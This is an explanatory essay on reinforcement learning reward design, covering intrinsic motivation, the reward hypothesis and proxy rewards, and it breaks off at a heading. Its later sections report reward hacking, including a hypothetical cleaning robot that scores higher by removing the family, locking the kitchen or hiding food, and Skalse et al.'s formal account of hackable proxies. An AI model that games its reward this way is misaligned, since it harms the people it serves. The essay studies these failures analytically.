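# Can an artificial agent build its own reward? Hand-specified and self-generated optimisation criteria

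## What is an optimisation criterion, and what would it mean for an agent to build its own?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system isn't shown the right action. It tries actions, receives a score for what follows, and shifts towards those that score well. Engineers usually write the scoring rule before learning starts, but some argue that a system could work out all or much of that rule by interacting with the world. Whether they are right depends heavily on what they mean, because "building its own reward" can describe anything from a routine by-product of learning to something nobody has yet built.

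An optimisation criterion is any standard that ranks outcomes as better or worse for a learning system. The most common kind is a reward function, a rule that gives the learner a number for each step of its experience. A programmer who breeds game-playing programs can instead count each program's wins at the end and copy the winners. Most of the argument, though, concerns reward functions. In reinforcement learning, only the reward function marks one outcome as better than another. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) goes further and calls it the only mechanism that shapes behaviour, which is slightly too strong, because the available actions and the habits a learner starts with also shape what it does.

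### Agent, reward and value

The framework has two parts, an agent and an environment, which interact in steps. At each step, the agent observes the state of the environment and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, which is a single number. For example, the agent might be a robot that collects empty drinks cans in an office. Its state might include the charge in its battery. Its actions might be to search, to wait for someone to bring it a can, or to return to its charger. Its engineers might set the reward at +1 for each can and −3 whenever the battery runs out and a person has to rescue the robot. The robot's rule for choosing an action in each state is its policy, and learning means changing the policy to receive more reward.

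More reward over what period? The usual target is the discounted return, a sum of all future rewards in which later ones count for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after it, and γ (gamma) is the discount, a number between 0 and 1. With a discount of 0.9, a can on the next step adds 1 to the return, a can one step later adds 0.9, and a can ten steps later adds about 0.35.

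The agent cannot know its return in advance, so most methods have it learn a value function, which forecasts the reward still to come from each state. A state's value can easily differ from its immediate reward. An empty corridor gives the robot no reward, but it may have a high value because it leads to the kitchen, where people leave their cans. The forecasts also help with credit assignment, the problem of working out which earlier actions contributed to a result. If turning into the corridor raises the forecast, the agent can credit the turn before it reaches a can.

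### A worked example: the cue, the wait and the food

The standard way to learn such forecasts is temporal-difference learning. Each time the agent moves from a state s to a new state s′ and collects a reward R, it adjusts its forecast V(s):

V(s) ← V(s) + α [R + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The term in brackets is the temporal-difference error. It is the difference between the old forecast, V(s), and a slightly better informed one, which is the reward just received plus the discounted forecast from the new state. The step size α (alpha) is the fraction of the error that the agent corrects at each update.

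Suppose a light comes on (the cue), a short wait follows, and then food arrives, which carries a reward of 1 and ends the trial. The discount is 0.9, the step size is 0.5, and both forecasts start at zero.

On the first trial the agent passes from the cue to the wait. There is no reward, and the wait has no value yet, so the error is zero and the cue stays at 0. Then the food comes. The error for the wait is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and half of that lifts the wait to 0.5. On the second trial the passage from cue to wait still brings no reward, but now it leads to a state worth 0.5. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, and the cue rises to 0.225. The food then moves the wait from 0.5 to 0.75. The values continue like this:

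| After trial | Value of the wait | Value of the cue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.225 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.938 | 0.619 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.9 |

The value of the wait tends to 1 because a reward of 1 follows it, and the value of the cue light tends to 0.9 because it comes one step earlier. No engineer assigned the light a value, since the reward function gives a number only to food.

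The new value matters because it can train other behaviour. If a lever switches on the light, and the agent first presses it after the cue's value has settled at 0.9, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 0 = 0.81, even though no food has arrived. A learner that strengthens actions in proportion to that error will then press the lever more often. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, compares this with animal learning. Psychologists call something that reinforces behaviour without any learning, such as food, a primary reinforcer. A learned (or secondary) reinforcer, such as money, gains that power by predicting a primary reinforcer or another learned one. Ivan Pavlov reported such a chain of predictions. His assistant trained a dog to salivate at a metronome that preceded food, then showed it a black square followed by the metronome alone. Within ten trials the dog salivated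 at the square, although food had never followed it.

A learned reinforcer loses its value when the reward it predicts stops coming. If the food stops after the values have settled, the cue's value stays at 0.9 for one trial, because the agent leaves the cue before discovering that the food is missing. The value then falls to 0.675, then to 0.45, and continues towards zero. So the agent has built its own reinforcer but cannot maintain it without the reward that the engineers supplied.

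### Intrinsic and extrinsic reward

In the 1940s the American psychologist Clark Hull held roughly that everything that motivates an animal is either a bodily need or a predictor of one. On this view, reducing a need such as hunger reinforces the behaviour that led to it, and whatever predicts the reduction becomes rewarding too. If that were right, the example above would be a fair small-scale model of all motivation. But Barto collects findings on curiosity that are hard to explain this way. Under some conditions hungry rats prefer exploring an unfamiliar space to eating, and rats will cross an electrified grid to reach somewhere new. Monkeys press a bar to look out of a window. In a 1950 experiment, rhesus monkeys spent hours learning to unlatch a mechanical puzzle that earned them no food or water.

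Most psychologists rejected the idea that curiosity is a learned reinforcer, something animals come to like because exploring has often led to food. Barto gives two reasons. Children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to connect exploring with the relief of any need. The chance to explore also stays reinforcing without new pairings with a reward such as food, whereas a learned reinforcer fades without them, as the light did. The second reason seems stronger, because this fading is what distinguishes learned reinforcers from primary ones. It suggests that curiosity is as primary as hunger, and Barto and his colleagues accordingly included it in the primary reward function of their artificial agents.

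Psychologists call behaviour like the monkeys' intrinsically motivated, meaning that the animal does it for its own sake. Extrinsically motivated behaviour aims at an external reward such as a prize or a high grade. Reinforcement learning seems at first to allow only extrinsic motivation, because in the standard diagram a component of the environment called the critic converts states into reward numbers and sends them to the agent.

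Barto replies that people misread the diagram when they take the agent to be a whole animal or robot. The agent is only the part that learns from reward. Everything else is its environment, including the rest of the body and the critic, which is part of the nervous system. A pat on the head is an external event, but the brain turns it into a reward signal. The body's condition also affects behaviour. Barto cites an experiment by Mollenauer in which hungry rats learned to run down an alley for food. Once well fed, they ran more slowly straight away, before they could have learned that the food was now less satisfying. In *Intrinsic Motivation For Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Barto and Şimşek redraw the diagram with the environment split into external and internal parts, put the critic in the internal part, and conclude that all reward is intrinsic in this picture.

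That conclusion answers the objection, but if every reward arises inside the organism, location cannot separate intrinsic rewards, such as satisfying curiosity, from extrinsic ones, such as a wage. Barto and Şimşek therefore distinguish them by purpose. An extrinsic reward function serves one particular problem, such as winning at backgammon, while an intrinsic one helps the agent learn across a wide class of problems. In his later chapter, Barto prefers a continuum to a sharp line. It runs from rewards such as those for eating, which bear directly on survival and reproduction, to rewards for play, whose benefits are remote and uncertain.

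Recent papers mostly define intrinsic reward by the information used to calculate it. *VendiRL* (2025), a framework for learning varied skills, describes intrinsic reward functions as evaluating variables internal to the agent. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires only that the reward depend on what the agent observes during its lifetime, without using hidden facts about the environment. Taken literally, the second definition would include a reward for raising a game score shown on the agent's screen, even though that reward is specific to one task. It is more useful to define intrinsic reward narrowly, as reward that depends on the agent's own states or learning, such as surprise or progress, and not on success at a set task. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* sorts current methods into three families, based on curiosity, entropy (roughly, variety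 in what the agent encounters) and competency.

Reinforcers are primary or learned depending on whether the agent had to acquire them, and rewards are intrinsic or extrinsic depending on what they measure, so neither distinction determines the other. Curiosity, for example, is usually both intrinsic and primary in an artificial agent, because an engineer wrote the formula for it.

A reward that comes from inside an agent is not necessarily one the agent made, and treating the two as the same causes much confusion. Barto and Şimşek conclude that a reinforcement learning system can meaningfully define its own internal rewards, but they show only that reward can arise inside the organism. In their demonstration, the simulated agent was built to treat changes in light and sound as salient, and the designers chose the rule that turned surprise at those events into reward. Moving the critic, which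 computes the reward, inside the robot does not put it under the control of the part that learns. The standard framework counts anything the learner cannot change at will as part of its environment, and this includes the reward calculation because it defines the learner's task.

*VendiRL* points out that intrinsic rewards typically depend on the agent's current knowledge, so the same action in the same state can earn a different reward later. Suppose the reward equals the agent's error in predicting whether a lamp will light. An agent that gives the event a probability of 0 earns 1 when it happens. After some practice, it gives the event a probability of 0.9 and earns 0.1. The engineer's rule that reward equals prediction error has stayed the same and only its input has changed, though from outside this can look like an agent revising its own motives.

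Barto and Şimşek warn that adding an intrinsic reward to an assigned one in effect redefines the problem, so an agent may pursue the intrinsic reward at the expense of its assigned goal. They suggest letting the intrinsic reward fade over time or limiting it to an early developmental phase.

### Four meanings of a self-built criterion

With these terms in place, the claim that an agent could build its own criterion turns out to cover at least four different claims:

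1. The agent learns values under a fixed reward function.
2. The agent sets its own subtasks under a fixed reward function.
3. The agent acquires or revises its reward function, under some outer criterion that ranks the candidates.
4. The agent has no criterion that was given at all.

The answer may well differ between items on the list, and evidence for an item near the top is not evidence for one further down.

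Nobody disputes that every agent with a value function learns values, as the agent in the worked example does with the light. Defenders of self-built criteria can fairly say that these learned values guide most of what such an agent does from moment to moment. Critics can also fairly reply that the values are forecasts of a reward that somebody else chose.

Setting its own subtasks gives the agent more control over what it pursues. The can-collecting robot might treat "reach the kitchen door" as a separate problem with its own goal and practise it until it becomes a reliable skill. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) lists methods in which agents generate, select and practise their own goals. But as long as the underlying reward function stays fixed, the number of cans collected still determines whether the practice was worth the time.

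Acquiring or revising the reward function is different because the reward values themselves can change. If the robot's makers care about how clean the office is at the end of the week, they could let a program try many reward functions, with different rewards for cans and different penalties for a flat battery, and keep the one that produces the cleanest office. On Barto's account, evolution did something similar for animals, with reproductive success in place of cleanliness. Nobody would have written the chosen reward function by hand, but the makers would still have chosen cleanliness as the standard for selecting it. The system has therefore built its own criterion if "criterion" means the reward function the learner works from, but not if it means the standard used to select that function.

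The claim that an agent could do without any given criterion is the most ambitious of the four and the hardest to state clearly. Some of its appeal comes from biology. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* observes that nature defines no reward function for living things, and infers that evolution must have produced some kind of intrinsic preferences in them. Whether animals therefore lack a given criterion depends on how one regards natural selection, which has no author but sorts creatures by results, as an outer criterion does. Tying an agent's reward to a measurable consequence such as battery charge would ground the reward in the world, but the agent still would not have created it.

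People who make the ambitious claim usually want something stronger. On the enactive view in cognitive science, things go well or badly for an organism because of how it is put together and what it must do to stay alive. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reviews several attempts to make artificial agents less dependent on external standards, including intrinsic motivation and methods that construct goals from experience. According to the review, these attempts have made standards of success less rigid, but full autonomy in the enactive sense "remains unrealized".

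*Is this machine playing?* describes a recent experiment that placed an already capable agent, Eko, in a simulated world with no online reward, no verifier and no curriculum to mark any activity as worth pursuing. Its designers looked at whether it would set itself tasks, create, experiment or play without being prompted. This is a fair test of what an agent does when nobody is scoring it, but a weaker test of whether an agent can do without a given criterion, because Eko had already been trained. Training adjusts a model against some score, so an agent that no longer receives one may still be acting on preferences that the earlier scoring produced.

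## Why might the criterion have to be given in advance?

Eko's case raises the suspicion that whenever an agent seems to have made its own standard, it has relied on an older one to do so. If this must always be the case, then every agent needs a given criterion, and the people who build learning systems have to supply one at the start. Most of the field works as if this were true. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduces reward functions by stating that sequential decision making relies on the user to define them. But that describes what engineers do, and showing that they have no alternative requires an argument.

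### The regress argument

The argument takes the form of a regress:

1. To learn by trial, an agent has to compare the outcomes of its trials.
2. To compare outcomes as better or worse, it needs a standard.
3. If the agent built that standard, some process must have selected it over other possible standards.
4. A process that selects one standard over others embodies a further standard.
5. No agent can have built an endless series of standards, so there is at least one that it did not build.

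An agent learning by trial has to compare outcomes, because if it responds to all of them in the same way, it will never come to favour one action over another. In *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, Herd, Read and colleagues (2018) start from the similar assumption that an agent with finite resources will probably learn very little if it acts and thinks at random. They include thinking because it takes time and computing power, so an agent has to choose which lines of reasoning to follow as well as which actions to take. They call whatever mechanism makes these choices a motivation system and hold that every intelligent agent needs one.

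The premise that comparing needs a standard is also true, but only in a modest sense of "standard". Herd and colleagues contrast an agent that represents an explicit goal with one whose goals are implicit in the relative strengths of its rewards, as they think ours are. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, requires even less. According to *Rich Sutton*, Matuschak's notes on an essay by Sutton, he borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that a system has a goal when it is useful for an observer to see it that way. On this view even a thermostat might have a goal. So the premise should say only that some outcomes strengthen the agent's behaviour and others don't. The agent need not be able to consult its standard, or have it written down anywhere.

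The argument's weak point is the word "selected". Suppose the can-collecting robot tosses a coin to decide whether it loses 3 points or 30 for a flat battery. The toss produces one standard rather than another, but no further standard favoured that result. The argument moves from "something caused the agent to have this standard" to "something ranked this standard above the others", and only the ranking would continue the regress.

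The coin doesn't help defenders of self-built criteria much, though. They want an agent that works out its standard from its dealings with the world, and a robot that tosses a coin hasn't worked out anything. If the robot tossed many times and kept the penalties that turned out well, it would need a standard for judging them, and the regress would start again. Either the agent reaches its standard by accident or it reaches it by applying another standard.

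Alexander (2021) meets a similar demand in *Can reinforcement learning learn itself?*, which asks whether reward could train an agent to design other learning agents. If the parent agent earns a reward for every child it designs, it will produce many simple ones, so its reward has to depend on a measure of how good the children are. Someone who shows that an agent can learn chess must then show that an agent can design agents that learn chess, then that an agent can design those designers, and so on. This series concerns what an advocate of reinforcement learning would have to demonstrate, not where standards come from, but it illustrates that giving the design work to an agent does not settle what counts as good design.

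The series of standards stops at whatever the robot started with, even if the standards revise each other in a circle. The robot might use its can count to adjust its tidiness score, and its tidiness score to adjust its can count, so that neither is exempt from revision. This design is coherent, but both scores already had some content when an engineer first switched the robot on, and the robot did nothing to put it there.

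### In advance of what?

People who say the criterion must be given in advance may mean that a person has to write it, that it has to be in place before learning starts, or that it can never change. The regress argument supports only the second claim.

The argument that the criterion must be given in advance does not require a person to supply it. The criterion that the agent did not build could have come from evolution, a manufacturing accident or another machine.

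The argument also doesn't show that the original standard has to last. Suppose the robot starts with its can count and discovers that it collects more cans when it works for a tidiness reward. It adopts the tidiness reward and deletes the can count. From then on it ranks outcomes by tidiness, including the outcome of restoring the can count. The robot needed the can count to choose the tidiness reward, but no longer has it. Some people hold that a rational agent would never change its final goal in this way, but that is a separate claim and needs its own argument.

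It isn't clear what keeping a criterion fixed would involve. Herd and colleagues discuss an agent with the hard-coded goal of maximising diamonds, which chemists can define quite simply by how carbon atoms attach to one another. As the agent learns about quarks and deeper layers of physics, it may apply that definition differently, so that different behaviour satisfies the same code.

The argument also sets no minimum on how much of the criterion must be given in advance, which leaves a good deal of room for an agent to build the rest. A detailed list of rewards for every household task would meet the requirement, but so would a bare tendency to repeat whatever improves the agent's predictions.

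### Survival without a represented criterion

The most serious reply is that natural selection, which has no author and stores no criterion, produced creatures that act effectively. *Reward is not enough* (Glukhov, 2022) therefore counts evolution among the things that reward maximisation cannot explain.

Suppose a hundred robots have random wiring and no reward function. Every Friday a technician scraps the robots with flat batteries and replaces them with copies of the others, adding a few random changes. After enough Fridays, most of the robots will probably head for a charger when their power runs low, although no robot has ever received a score. A criterion therefore needs neither an author who has it in mind nor a place in the machine where it is stored.

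But the robots did not build the arrangement in which the technician copies working machines and scraps flat ones. If the technician had scrapped the noisy robots instead, quiet ones would have spread. In nature, facts about bodies, food and reproduction take the technician's place, and organisms don't choose those facts before they begin to learn. So the reply still depends on something that the agent did not build to sort the outcomes, which is the modest form of the regress argument's conclusion.

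It also concedes that selection works on populations, and that no animal can learn from its own death. An animal that learns within its lifetime needs signals it can survive, such as pain and hunger, to stand in for death, and evolution had to supply the first of these before the learning started. Survival therefore explains where an animal's starting criterion came from, but does not show that the animal could have learned without one.

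A defender of self-generated criteria may still object that survival is merely a fact, and that calling it a standard implies a judgement nobody made. That seems fair, but then the dispute is largely about the word "standard", and the defender still has no example of a learner that built everything that sorts its outcomes.

### The reward hypothesis

The regress argument leaves open what form the starting criterion takes. It could be a number, a ranking, a set of rules or several competing urges. Reinforcement learning's proposal is the reward hypothesis, which Sutton put forward in 2004, according to Taha in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives. The hypothesis concerns what reward can express. David Silver and his co-authors make the much stronger claim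 that maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence.

Whether the hypothesis is true depends on what one means by a goal. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, take a goal to be a preference ordering over histories, where a history is a record of everything the agent observes and does. Since the world is uncertain, the ordering also covers gambles between histories. They then prove that a reward function of the usual kind can represent the ordering if and only if it meets five conditions:

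- **Completeness.** For any two prospects, the goal ranks one above the other or counts them as equally good.
- **Transitivity.** If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence.** If A is better than B, then a gamble that yields A or else C is better than a gamble with the same odds that yields B or else C.
- **Continuity.** If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
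- **Temporal γ-indifference.** Putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the gap between them by a factor that depends only on that step.

The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. Whoever meets them has preferences that match the expected value of some utility function u, which gives every history a number. That already yields a reward of sorts, since each new step can earn whatever it adds to the utility of the history so far. But to calculate this reward one may need to remember the entire history. Engineers nearly always want a Markov reward, which depends only on the most recent step, and this is where the fifth condition comes in. It allows one to write

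u(t · h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

Here t is a step, h is the history that follows it, r(t) is the reward for the step and γ(t) is the discount, which may now vary from step to step. Suppose history A is better than history B by 10 units, and the same step, with a discount of 0.9, comes before both. The reward for that step is the same in both cases, so it cancels, and the discount reduces A's advantage to 9 units.

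The theorem applies whether the preferences belong to the agent or to a designer who wants the agent to act on them, so it shows how to translate a preference ordering into rewards but not who has to supply the ordering. Abel and Ho (2026) argue in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that a reward of 7, for example, has meaning only through the preferences it helps to express. If the robot's engineers changed its rewards from +1 and −3 to +10 and −30, it would rank its policies exactly as before. Asking where an agent's reward function came from therefore means asking where its preferences came from, which the numbers alone cannot show.

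### A task that no Markov reward can express

Even someone who knows exactly what she wants may be unable to express it as a Markov reward. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Dabney and colleagues imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind for a learning agent, Bob. Alice can define the task by listing the policies she would accept. A reward function expresses her task if every policy on the list gets more reward than every policy not on it.

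One of their counterexamples has only two states and two actions. To put it in household terms, let Bob be a robot that goes back and forth between a kitchen and a hall, and can either sweep or polish in each. Alice wants him to do one job in the kitchen and the other in the hall, and doesn't mind which goes where. Over the whole run, suppose sweeping the kitchen earns a total of a and polishing it earns b, while sweeping the hall earns c and polishing it earns d. The four policies then have these values:

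| Kitchen | Hall | Value | Acceptable to Alice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep | Polish | a + d | Yes |
| Polish | Sweep | b + c | Yes |
| Sweep | Sweep | a + c | No |
| Polish | Polish | b + d | No |

The values of the two acceptable policies add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the values of the two unacceptable ones. Whatever numbers Alice picks, the acceptable policies therefore cannot both be worth more than both unacceptable ones. Markov reward cannot express the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid of squares for much the same reason. The reward is set for one square at a time, while the task depends on how the choices across squares fit together.

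Abel and colleagues found such tasks in nearly every setting they tested. For each setting, they drew 200 random lists of acceptable policies, mostly in environments with four states and three actions, and checked whether any reward function could express each one. More lists could not be expressed this way when the acceptable policies differed more from one another.

The cleaning example breaks temporal γ-indifference, because the better job in the hall depends on what Bob did in the kitchen. But if his state includes a record of his last job, Alice can reward him for switching. Bowling and colleagues note that later work by Abel and others resolves the counterexample with a richer state of this kind. The problem therefore arises when neither the reward nor the state takes account of the past. This is a real limit on the rewards that engineers usually write, but it gives little reason to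 reject the reward hypothesis and conclude that some tasks cannot be expressed by any reward.

The same paper also shows that, for some tasks, one reward function works in one environment and a different one works in another, but none works in both. Alice must then know which environment Bob will face before she writes his reward. If she doesn't, it may be sensible to leave part of the reward open until Bob has observed some of the environment, which is roughly what advocates of self-built criteria recommend. This is consistent with the regress argument, as long as Bob starts with some way of filling in the rest.

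### Do goals have to meet the conditions?

Each of the theorem's assumptions is also open to objection. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) argue that the reward hypothesis is one of the assumptions the field should hold more loosely. Their main example is completeness, the assumption that any two prospects can be compared. Some philosophers think that values such as happiness and justice are incomparable, so that neither is better and they aren't equally good either. A reward function cannot express this because it gives each prospect a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

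Transitivity can fail when several people share a goal, though it otherwise looks like a safer assumption. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) describes pooled judgements in which one response beats a second, the second beats a third, and the third beats the first. The differences in reward around such a loop have to add up to zero, but the judgements require all three to be positive. The group has no single ranking for a reward to express, so the problem isn't really with using reward to express goals.

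Independence rules out some goals that seem sensible. Suppose an engineer wants a robot to collect as many cans as possible, provided that it has no more than one flat battery a week on average. Each week, plan A brings in 50 cans with one flat battery, and plan B brings in 80 cans with two. She prefers A, because B breaks her limit. Now suppose she tosses a fair coin each week to choose between one of these plans and plan C, which brings in 30 cans with no flat batteries. Mixing A with C gives an average of 40 cans and half a flat battery. Mixing B with C gives 55 cans and one flat battery, which is within the limit, so she prefers the mixture with B. Mixing both plans with C in the same proportion has reversed her preference, which violates independence.

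Bowling and colleagues discuss a case of this kind and conclude that constrained goals do not always fit their notion of goals and purposes. Their position is consistent, but the engineer plainly has a purpose. The better conclusion is that the reward hypothesis holds for goals that meet the five conditions, and that some reasonable goals do not meet them. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan reach a similar conclusion and recommend that researchers stay open to other ways of describing goals. One option is to use several rewards at once. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) shows that this is enough to characterise any set of deterministic policies, including Alice's.

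Alexander (2020), in *The Archimedean trap*, objects to the usual practice of using real numbers as rewards. A series of real numbers that keeps rising by at least some fixed amount eventually passes any given number, but the values of some outcomes may not behave this way. For example, a surgeon might face an unending series of bad procedures, each significantly worse than the last but all significantly better than killing the patient. If each procedure's penalty is at least one point larger than the one before, the penalties will eventually exceed any finite penalty for death. If the penalties level off instead, the later procedures will have almost equal penalties even though each is still significantly worse than the last.

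Alexander argues that making the penalty for death enormous does not solve the problem, and gives an example with two buttons. The red button always pays 1. The blue button pays an infinite reward on its 1st, 2nd, 4th and 8th presses, and so on, with the press number doubling each time, and otherwise pays nothing. An agent should keep pressing blue. If the infinite reward is replaced with a million, however, then after press 1,048,576 the agent needs another 1,048,576 presses to earn its next million, and pressing red that many times would pay more. The designer could make the payment grow with the waits, but Alexander points out that the designer would then have worked out the right behaviour and written it into the reward.

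This is a sound objection to the claim that real-valued reward can express every conceivable goal. It matters less in practice, because hospitals have finitely many procedures and no agent presses buttons for ever. Alexander also claims more in his title than he shows. He argues only that an artificial general intelligence should be able to attempt such tasks, and a system could do that without having learned from rewards that measure them perfectly. He proposes either telling the agent which actions are preferable or using a number system with infinite quantities. Both remedies change the form of the criterion, but somebody would still have to supply it.

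### Must there be a single signal?

A broader objection is that intelligent systems don't run on a single reward signal. Loosemore, in *Is Global Reinforcement Learning (RL) a Fantasy?*, an essay from about 2016, grants that reinforcement learning works in small circuits where the reward is clear and the behaviour is short, but denies that it could control a whole mind. His evidence is the history of behaviourism, the school of psychology that tried to explain behaviour through links between stimuli, actions and rewards. Someone who goes to college may wait ten years for the job that makes it worthwhile, and she didn't learn of the benefits by trying college repeatedly. To explain such cases, behaviourists kept adding to their basic mechanism, until psychologists noticed that the additions were providing the whole explanation. Loosemore questions why a procedure that maximises one number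 should make the final decision in a system with thousands of cooperating parts.

Commenters on the essay replied that Loosemore was criticising the wrong target, because in modern usage any method that learns to obtain more reward counts as reinforcement learning, including methods that model the world and plan years ahead. Loosemore answered that modelling and planning were more of the same extra machinery. Both sides have a point, because a reward can determine what a system is trying to achieve while explaining very little about how it achieves it.

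His forecast now looks wrong. He predicted that learning to cook a meal by reinforcement would take all the computing power in the local galactic cluster, and that anything cleverer would take even more. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train general-purpose systems on far harder problems than the hovering helicopters he made fun of. However, those systems usually learn from huge amounts of text first, so he could fairly say that much of their ability doesn't come from reinforcement learning.

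Herd and colleagues summarise Loosemore's alternative as a system in which a great many concepts carry some motivational value. No single concept controls the system, and together they keep it steady when its understanding of any one of them shifts. This may well describe human motivation better than a lone reward signal does. But the system still has to favour some plans over others, and its concepts need initial values, or a rule for acquiring them, before it can begin. A reward function could also describe the system's preferences even if the machine contains no reward signal. If those preferences meet Bowling's five conditions, a single reward function ranks every history exactly as the many concepts do together.

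## What goes wrong when people write the criterion by hand?

Engineers can know that some reward function expresses a goal without knowing how to write it. They usually start from a short description of the task, such as "keep the kitchen clean", and the behaviour that scores best on that description may be nothing like what they intended. These failures are the main practical reason for wanting an agent to work out some of its criterion itself.

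### The kitchen robot

The kitchen example comes from a defence of simple rewards, *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which argues that an agent maximising a single reward in a rich enough environment would develop most or all of the abilities that people associate with intelligence. A robot rewarded only for cleanliness would have to tell dirty utensils from clean ones, remember where they are, follow conversation well enough to predict the next mess, and encourage young children to make less mess. The paper suggests that the choice of reward may hardly matter for developing these abilities. An agent that earned +1 for every round pebble it collected might eventually have to understand tides, invent tools and set up a company to collect more.

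Glukhov replies that a robot could also maximise cleanliness by destroying every source of mess, including the utensils, the pets, the children and their parents. Suppose the robot receives a reward of 1 for each hour in which the kitchen is clean. If the family's cooking and eating make the kitchen dirty for four hours a day, a helpful robot can get at most 20 a day, while one that gets rid of the family can get 24.

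This does little to weaken the claim about abilities, since getting rid of a family against its will would take a good deal of perception and planning. But it shows that a reward can produce great ability without the behaviour anyone wanted, and Silver and colleagues' hypothesis is only about ability.

The obvious fix is to add constraints, such as a large penalty for hurting anyone. The robot might then lock the kitchen door, which also earns 24, and if the engineers penalise that, it might hide the food. Glukhov accepts that engineers can build constraints into the reward or the kitchen, but points out that a person has to think of them. When a parakeet or a toddler joins the household, someone has to check that the old constraints still work. A more capable robot also needs more constraints. Constraints may well make the robot safer, but the engineers' work shifts from defining "clean"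 to specifying a growing list of exceptions.

Silver and colleagues suggest in a footnote that a person could judge cleanliness by occasional inspection. This is a better fix, because an inspector who found the family missing would presumably not give a high mark. But the reward is then the inspector's approval, and most of the specification is her unwritten judgment. Her mark also comes only after the harm is done. As Glukhov says, it is absurd to expect a robot to learn by trial and error that it must not kill. Engineers could let the robot make its mistakes in a simulator, but they would have to decide what counts as harm there too.

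### Several objectives in one number

Households want other things besides a clean kitchen, and these often conflict. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, argue that a single number cannot deal adequately with such conflicts, and that an agent should receive a separate reward for each objective. Silver and colleagues had already answered that one number can represent a weighted combination of objectives. Vamplew and colleagues reply that no weighting will select certain compromises. Suppose a family scores three cleaning routines for cleanliness and quiet:

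| Routine | Cleanliness | Quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Scrub all day | 10 | 0 |
| Clean after meals | 4 | 4 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 10 |

If cleanliness has a weight of w and quiet has a weight of 1 − w, the three routines are worth 10w, 4 and 10(1 − w). The first or the last is always worth at least 5, so the robot will never choose the second, cleaning after meals, although many families would want it to. Changing the weights only switches the robot from one extreme to the other.

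But a single number doesn't have to be a weighted sum. If the reward is the lower of the two scores, the routines earn 0, 4 and 0, so the robot cleans after meals. Vamplew and colleagues also mention lexicographic orderings, in which no amount of quiet could make up for any loss of safety. No single number can represent such orderings in general, because they violate the continuity condition in Bowling's theorem. But when the robot chooses from a short list of routines, a large enough weight on safety gives the same ranking.

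Their other main argument is that priorities change. Engineers might train a self-driving car on one reward that combines travel time, comfort, safety and fuel. If fuel becomes much more expensive, they have to rewrite the reward and retrain the car. A car with separate rewards could learn several policies in advance and switch between them immediately. The engineers could instead include the price of fuel in the state and let the reward depend on it, but only if they had foreseen that the price would matter.

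Vamplew and colleagues concede that such practical points do not refute a theoretical hypothesis. They make a good case for keeping objectives separate during design, when people are still arguing about the trade-offs and want to see which one went wrong. Once people have settled the trade-offs, a single number is usually enough. People still have to specify separate rewards. Vamplew and colleagues say that humans are the only available source of ethics and general goals, and they want an agent to refer unfamiliar trade-offs to people where it can. Their example is a parrot loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production.

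### When is a simplified reward safe to maximise?

An engineer who cannot write down everything she wants will write something simpler, known as a proxy reward, and hope that raising the proxy never makes things worse. In 2022 Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave what they describe as the first formal definition of when this hope fails. Let J₁(π) be the return that a policy π can expect under the proxy, and J₂(π) its expected return under the true reward. The two reward functions are hackable if there are policies π and π′ with

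J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Changing from π to π′ then raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The table lists the rewards for the rooms in that order:

| True reward | Proxy | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes: the attic alone outscores the other two rooms |
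| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes: attic and bedroom outscore the kitchen |

Even the two safe proxies are safe only if the robot's policy never involves chance. In the first row, for example, a robot that always cleans just the kitchen has a true reward of 1 and a proxy reward of 0. A robot that tosses a coin and cleans the attic only on heads averages 0.5 on both, so the proxy ranks it higher although it does half as much useful work.

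Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in every environment. If the agent may use any policy, including random ones, two reward functions are unhackable only when they rank all policies identically or when one of them gives every policy the same value. The proof is simplest for policies that can toss a coin once and stick to the result. Suppose both functions rank the same policy best and the same policy worst. Choosing between those two with a biased coin can give a policy at any point on the scale from worst to best. If the functions place some third policy at different points on that scale, a coin with a bias between those points gives a policy that scores higher than the third on one function and lower on the other.

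A reward for a narrow task, such as cleaning the kitchen and nothing else, is therefore always hackable if its author also cares about the rest of the house. This is a strict standard, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A single bad pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, however small the loss and however unlikely training is to move from one policy to the other. The robot that maximises the first proxy in the table cleans two rooms and does no harm. If the agent has only finitely many policies, a useful unhackable proxy always exists. Still, Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and others, who wrote proxies by hand for nine settings and found reward hacking in five.

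### Means treated as ends

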